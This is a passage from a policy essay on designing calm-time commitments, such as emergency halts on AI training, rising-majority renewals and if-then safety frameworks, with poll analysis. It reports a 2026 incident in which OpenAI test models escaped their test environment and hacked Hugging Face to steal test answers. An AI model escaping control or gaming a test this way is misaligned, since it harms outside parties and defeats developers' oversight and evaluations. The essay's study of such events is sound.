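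An expiry date achieves little if renewal is easy. Israel's state of emergency expires after a year at most, but a simple majority can renew it, and *Permanent Emergency* reports that Israel has done so regularly since 1948. In France, emergency powers outlasted the emergency because they became part of ordinary law.

Forbidding renewal solves this problem. Poland's constitution limits an emergency to 90 days plus one extension of 60, whatever the circumstances. Ackerman warns that such a limit invites officials to break the law if the danger continues, but the ancient Romans kept to one. Their dictators could serve for only six months, and none of about 90 in three centuries overstayed.

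Ackerman's solution is to make each renewal harder than the last. He proposed it for the power to detain suspects after a terrorist attack, which he thought politicians would be tempted to keep for too long. The government could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any further extension 80%. In a legislature of 100 members, the number of members needed to end the emergency would therefore fall from 50 to 41, then 31, then 21.

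Ackerman expects this to help legislators who have doubts but do not want to look weak. They can vote for the emergency when fear is highest, then oppose a later extension and point to their earlier support. South Africa has a simpler version, in which extensions after the first few months require a 60% vote in parliament. But one party held 266 of the 400 seats when Ackerman was writing, so it could have met that threshold alone.

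Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his cure. If politicians cannot resist a panic, for instance, it is hard to see why they would adopt his scheme after an attack, or leave it alone after the next one. This is less of a problem for a rule that voters adopt in a calm period. Vermeule's argument in *Optimizing Constitutionalism* is more troubling for the halt. He points out that biases lie on all sides, so a precaution against one of them can defeat itself. Rising majorities suit Ackerman's purpose because he mainly fears that emergencies will last too long. But a halt on AI training could also end too soon, if people tire of it or fear for their jobs, and rising majorities would make that easier.

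Delays work in both directions, but only if they outlast the feeling they are meant to guard against. Three weeks is ample for a fright as short as the nurse's, but if the fear lasts two months, parliament will still be frightened at the second vote. Calm voters are likely to choose the length badly. The impact bias would lead them to overestimate how long the fear will last and so make the delay too long, while the empathy gap would lead them to underestimate how hard people will push to abolish the delay once they are afraid.

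A standing panel can respond to facts that no voter foresaw, but its members would be too used to accident reports to sense the public's distress. They may also be afraid to suspend a popular halt, since everyone would blame them for the next accident. Ackerman's plan for overseeing emergencies offers one safeguard against a panel that serves the government. He would give the opposition most of the seats on the oversight committees and let the majority choose each chair from three opposition nominees.

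### Rewriting the 90-day rule

Suppose the spring voters add three of these devices to their rule. The halt still starts on the evening of the accident, without a vote. Parliament can lift it early only by voting to do so twice, 21 days apart. A panel can suspend it at once, but only if it publishes a finding that the halt does not reduce the danger, and parliament must confirm the suspension within two weeks. After 90 days the halt expires unless parliament extends it. Each extension lasts 60 days. The first needs a simple majority, and later ones need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

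On day 60, a rival country announces a more capable model, and 110 of the 200 members vote to lift the halt. They have to vote again on day 81. If the announcement turns out to be exaggerated, some of them may change their minds. If the motion passes again, the halt ends nine days early. A first vote after day 69 would have no effect, because the halt would expire before the second vote. The delay therefore guarantees at least 21 days of halt after an accident. It also makes the last three weeks, when people are likely to be most tired of the halt, almost impossible to cut short.

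The panel can suspend the halt if the facts change. For example, if investigators find on day 7 that the system escaped through a flaw in every model already in use, the panel can do so the next day, and engineers can concentrate on repairs. Parliament then has until day 22 to confirm the suspension. Without the panel, parliament would have to keep the halt until at least day 28, even if every member agreed it was useless. But the panel could be wrong, and a new training run might cause a second accident through the same flaw before parliament votes.

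On day 90, 116 members (58%) vote to extend the halt to day 150. On day 150 the same 116 vote to extend it again, but they now need 120 votes, so the halt ends even though most members want to keep it. This is the result Ackerman would hope for if the 116 are still acting on the fear they felt in the first week. But if the escaped system is still running on outside computers, the country may badly need the halt that has just fallen four votes short. The voters could reduce this risk by letting a simple majority extend the halt for as long as the panel certifies that the system is still at large. That would give the panel much more power and give the developer a strong reason to lobby it.

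None of these provisions stops parliament from passing a separate law on day 3 that closes every data centre for five years. A cooling-off period could make such a law lapse after 60 days unless parliament passed it again. But if the cooling-off period is an ordinary law, the same frightened majority can repeal it that evening. It would hold only if the spring referendum had required more than a simple majority to repeal it, and voters would then have to accept that it also applies when their fear is justified.

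## Calm-time commitments about alarming AI developments

The spring voters are hypothetical, and most real commitments about AI come from companies, legislatures and policy institutes rather than voters. Some are promises that a company can withdraw at any time, some are laws, and others are drafts prepared for use in a crisis.

### Who has promised what

The best-known kind is the if-then commitment, a promise to adopt specified safeguards or halt if an AI system shows a specified capability or behaviour. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute. In his main example, the trigger is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then prevent users from getting such help and thieves from stealing the model. If it can't do both, it must not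 release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests suggest that the capability is near.

This trigger depends on what a model can do, so it can take effect before anyone is hurt. A worrying test result would probably frighten the public much less than the deaths in the ambulance case. Many if-then commitments could therefore take effect while most people are still calm, and the empathy gap would matter less than it does for the referendum.

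Karnofsky also thought that such promises could appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Someone who expects the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the promise to require little more than testing. This compromise works only in advance, because once a model passes the threshold, the sceptic knows that the full safeguards are due and may want to renegotiate.

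By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans for one. The promises varied in firmness. Anthropic committed to pausing development if necessary, whereas Google DeepMind kept the option of adding further checks instead.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how some governments now require or encourage these frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, although each developer describes its own tests and precautions. The European Union's voluntary code asks companies to define at least one level of capability that no current model has reached. Zhang and colleagues want China to make such policies compulsory for its leading developers.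 China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

They compare these measures to building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit harm once a fire has started. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has proposed something closer to fire escapes. It wants governments to agree on red lines before a crisis, draft treaties in advance, and create emergency powers that start automatically under stated conditions. These powers could include temporary restrictions on AI systems, subject to court oversight. Writers on forums such as LessWrong have also argued for preparing plans before a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that is widely taken as evidence of greater danger.

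An automatic power is fully an advance choice, because it takes effect unless somebody stops it. A draft treaty mainly saves time, since governments must still decide whether to adopt it. Chatham House gives the example of an American-led plan to phase down certain greenhouse gases, which was ready years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. If people drafting in calm times misjudge what a frightened public will want, a government can decline to adopt their treaty, but an automatic power will already be in force.

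Voters elected the legislators who passed California's law, but that is different from asking them what they would want after an accident. They had even less say in the companies' frameworks. A commitment can therefore fail to reflect citizens' wishes because someone else made it, even if nobody mispredicted anything.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The company argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would be less able to do safety research.

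The reversal doesn't look much like the one empathy gap research would predict. Anthropic reversed its promise five months before the year's most alarming incident, and its stated reason was competition. It may have learned something about its rivals since making the promise. If it had hoped they would accept equally strict limits, it had misjudged them rather than its own future state of mind.

Another possible explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to be persuaded by arguments for what one already wants. A company that has invested heavily in its next model has a strong incentive to find the case against pausing convincing. The argument about careless rivals could still be correct even though it suits Anthropic, but Anthropic's stake in the conclusion makes it a poor judge of whether its own promise still applies.

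A promise that depended on what competitors did would have addressed the problem more openly, but each company might then have waited for the others to stop first. The 90-day rule avoids this by stopping every developer in the country at once. It doesn't cover developers abroad, so competition from them could eventually lead a government to abandon it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of models and data. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified two of its models as responsible on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face first disclosed the attack. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking, according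 to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* notes that this was the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own.

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes industry pressure on OpenAI to explain what had happened. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build better defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander welcomed a letter that he thought would bring the leading companies and supporters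 of a pause a little closer together, but Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

The incident also tested existing promises. Platformer reports that some safety experts thought it showed OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2024 version of OpenAI's framework, which Karnofsky's primer describes, the company could not develop a model further if it still scored "critical" after safeguards. But the framework was voluntary, so OpenAI would have had to enforce the rule on itself during a public scandal, before it had finished investigating. Like the official who fears being wrong in public, a company in that position has strong reasons to wait for more evidence.

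The referendum's trigger would have been hard to apply too. The models had clearly acted outside their developer's control, but the rule also requires harm to outsiders. A strict official might count the break-in as harm and halt every large training run in the country for 90 days because of stolen test answers. A lenient one would wait until somebody was injured. Both could claim to be following the voters' instructions, although many voters had probably pictured something much worse.

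### An argument against committing now

The July breach also offers a chance to test a general argument against deciding in advance. The argument has four premises:

1. The people who make commitments now are calm.
2. An alarming event will put the public in a hot state.
3. Calm people mispredict how this will change their wishes, and the direction of the error is known.
4. When the earlier and later wishes conflict, the later ones have the better claim.

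If all four are true, today's commitments will systematically differ from what citizens want when the moment arrives. But people who foresaw how their wishes would change could write the rule accordingly. And without knowing the direction of the error, nobody could say whether a commitment was too strict or too lax.

### Whether people are calm now

Polls from the autumn of 2026 suggest that the public is not calm about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will harm people on their own initiative. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another September poll, in which about two-thirds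 of people saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. If these people are in a hot state, the commitments they support this autumn are subject to the hot-to-cold error and may seem too strict to them later.

But people can believe that something is very dangerous without feeling frightened when asked about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Someone terrified of AI would be very unlikely to leave it out. The survey predates the breach, though, so voters may not have been as calm in the autumn.

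The long-term figures also look more like settled opinion than fear. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether people feel more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. A fright rarely lasts that long, so in Loewenstein's terms, a change in tastes or beliefs explains the figures better than a temporary rise in a visceral factor.

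The premise is therefore roughly true of the public, but not of every commitment. A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, Delangue, whose own company had just been the victim, wrote that the first autonomous cyberattack by an AI agent deserved "an unprecedented response". Any rule he drafted that week could easily have reflected a passing emotional state, which is much less likely of the law California passed ten months earlier. Anyone correcting a commitment for emotion should therefore first find out who wrote it and when.

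### Whether an alarming event arouses the public

Several earlier incidents attracted little lasting attention. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign. Pew Research Center's measure of concern was 50% the June before the disclosure and 52% the June after. But an annual survey could easily miss a short fright, even if the whole country had been badly shaken for four days, as the nurse was.

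The response to the July breach is easier to study because pollsters asked some of the same questions shortly before and after it. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the September poll both asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI's progress. It asked what appears to be the same question from 25 to 27 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure.

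| Answer | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% | 53% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | 63% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Democrats) | 71% | 68% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Independents) | 59% | 65% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (Republicans) | 66% | 56% |

Neither overall figure rose, though sampling error could hide a small increase. YouGov's July poll has a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If the earlier poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points. The measured change was a fall of 2 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. The polls would almost certainly have detected a rise of 10 points.

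Polls by other organisations fit this picture. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports 64% in October. Pollsters word their questions differently, so the one-point difference is not evidence of a change in opinion.

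The polls show that the breach did not persuade many new people that AI was moving too fast, but they could have missed a large change in how strongly people felt. Nearly two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, and the question gave them no way to express greater alarm. Someone who would give up far more for a halt when frightened than when calm could give the same answer both times.

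The changes within each party are harder to interpret. If each group made up about a third of the sample, chance could easily explain the six-point rise among Independents, and the ten-point fall among Republicans is barely large enough to be noteworthy. Republicans may also have been reacting to an order that the Trump administration issued on 2 June, the day after the first poll ended. The order modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. Because it came from their own party's president, it could have reassured them that the government was dealing with the problem.

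Two other surveys cannot settle the matter. The latest wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement. The last wave of a Rutgers University survey ran from early July to 1 August, so it combines answers from before and after the announcement.

The breach apparently alarmed people who work on AI far more than it alarmed the public, understandably, since nobody died and many people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. A fatal failure of ambulance services would be very different, and the evidence from September 2001 suggests that attacks on that scale do arouse strong emotion. The premise is plausible for a disaster of that kind, but it seems to be false for a warning shot that kills nobody.

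### Whether people mispredict the change

Researchers cannot show that people mispredict how an incident will change their wishes without knowing what those people predicted, and none of these polls included that question. The repeated questions concern general attitudes to AI and do not measure support for a halt before and after July. Our World in Data notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare, and without it this part of the argument is untested.

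Polls that only look comparable can't fill the gap. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on its development until it is proven safe. In Quinnipiac's poll a year later, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. The apparent halving of support, despite the breach in between, may reflect the answer options. Quinnipiac offered four, and 47% of people chose to slow development down. Many of them might have supported a pause without that milder alternative.

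Comparing polls can mislead even when the same pollster ran them. In early May, YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, eight points more than in late July. The May answers add up to 100%, which suggests that people could not say they were unsure. Adding that option tends to lower every other figure, because some people choose it.

Opinion within political groups can also change a lot while the overall figure stays stable. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it stood at 46%. Over the same period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Liberals and conservatives have also diverged in their fear of AI. According to YouGov's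 *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

These changes took years, so passing emotion probably didn't cause them. They suggest that which way views shift in the future may depend on who is in government and how the parties respond. A Democrat and a Republican who held similar views in 2024 would have been wrong to expect that they would still agree two years later.

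Quinnipiac's March poll may show a different error. Seventy percent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs available, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. One of the researchers, Tamilla Triantoro, suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher labour market than to picture themselves losing out. The two answers are consistent, because openings can fall while most workers keep their jobs. But if Triantoro is right, many people will want more protection from AI once their own jobs are at risk than they now expect to want.

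The experiments on cravings, embarrassment and ownership provide much better evidence that calm people underestimate how much their wishes will change than evidence of which way they will change. They don't show whether an AI accident would make people want a longer halt or a shorter one, which depends on whether people mainly fear AI or unemployment. The argument therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that commitments made in calm times may be badly wrong about what people will want, but nobody yet knows whether to correct them towards longer or shorter halts.

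### Whether later wishes should prevail

The last premise is about authority, so polls cannot settle it. It also depends on which later wish one means, since people may want one thing while frightened and endorse another a year later. There is also a practical problem, as the July breach showed, because people become alarmed before they have much information. Two days after the disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. Anyone who demanded a permanent halt that week knew little more than the headlines.

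Those who wrote their commitments years earlier knew even less about this particular breach. People's wishes are probably best informed some months after an incident, when investigators have reported and fear has faded. A government cannot wait that long if the danger is still spreading. This supports an automatic response that lasts only until people can make an informed decision. It gives no reason to follow either the calm drafters or the frightened public on permanent measures.

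The claim that later wishes should prevail is also much weaker for companies than for citizens. Voters who repeal the 90-day rule are changing a rule they made, and they bear its risks themselves. When a developer withdraws a promise to pause, much of the added risk falls on people who had no part in the decision and may have relied on the promise. The developer's change of mind might still be justified, but its new preference alone gives the public no reason to accept the change.

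### The case for committing early

The same errors can also be a reason to commit in advance. Someone who knows she will soon be unable to judge a question well has a reason to answer it now, as Ulysses did. With AI, people may be unable to judge well because they are panicking, have too much at stake, or have stopped noticing the danger.

Panic is the most obvious of these. Chatham House argues that decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch. Frightened governments may adopt whatever measure is available, so it helps to have a good one ready. But the polls after July show no sign of panic, and a prepared draft prevents much of the harm of haste. Fear of panic is therefore a better reason to prepare options than to bind anyone to them.

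The argument from motivated reasoning is more convincing. After an incident, the people who know most about it usually work for the company that caused it and have the most to lose from a halt. They can sincerely conclude that the incident didn't quite meet the threshold for one. Before an incident, no company knows whether it will be at fault, so each has some reason to accept a fair threshold. The public seems to understand the problem, since 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

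Anthropic's decision supports the argument for committing in advance, because it shows that a company's judgment about pausing can change when a pause would soon hurt it. But it also shows that a voluntary promise cannot bind the company to its earlier judgment, which weakens the argument. People who want to commit early to guard against such a change should therefore seek laws that someone other than the developer enforces.

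Habituation could be just as important and is easier to overlook. Repetition makes jokes less funny and shocking pictures less shocking, and it may also make AI incidents less alarming. Suppose the first incident affects 100 computers and each later one affects 30% more than the last. If people react only when an incident affects at least twice as many computers as the one before, they will never react, even though the tenth incident will affect about 1,060. A rule that requires a halt once an incident affects 1,000 computers would take effect at that point, even if everyone had become used to such news.

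Becoming less alarmed can also be a sensible response to experience. If ten incidents pass without serious harm, people have some evidence that such incidents are less dangerous than they first seemed. A fixed trigger does not change with this evidence, so it is easier to defend if it measures something that stays important however often it happens, such as deaths or a capability that would make mass killing easier. A trigger based only on the number of escapes would be much harder to justify.

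The weak public response to the July breach is a reason for advocates to seek commitments early rather than wait for an incident, which may change very few minds and may not create demand for action by itself. But the same polls show that public opinion was not the main obstacle. In September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Judging by the June survey, people lacked any sense that the issue was urgent.

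People who write a rule while calm may make it too weak, like the citizen who rejected a halt that she would later gladly have paid for. They may also choose the wrong trigger, as the difficulty of applying the 90-day rule to the July breach suggests. It is therefore safer to treat an early rule as a minimum that the public can add to later than as a complete answer, though additions made in the first days of fear would need time limits too.

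A law requiring independent standards could survive quite large errors in people's predictions of their own views, because more than 36 people in every 100 would have to change sides before support fell below half. By comparison, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 14 points in about a year in Quinnipiac's polls, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose by the same amount in about eight months in Pew's. A halt has no comparable margin, because its support ranges from 30% to nearly two-thirds depending on how the pollster asks.

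Even the 86% agreement may be less firm than it looks, because people can agree with a pollster without having to do anything. In the dancing experiments, far more people expected to perform than agreed to when the offer was real. Most citizens would find safety standards easier to accept than a solo dance, but they would find a halt that threatened their jobs much harder to accept.
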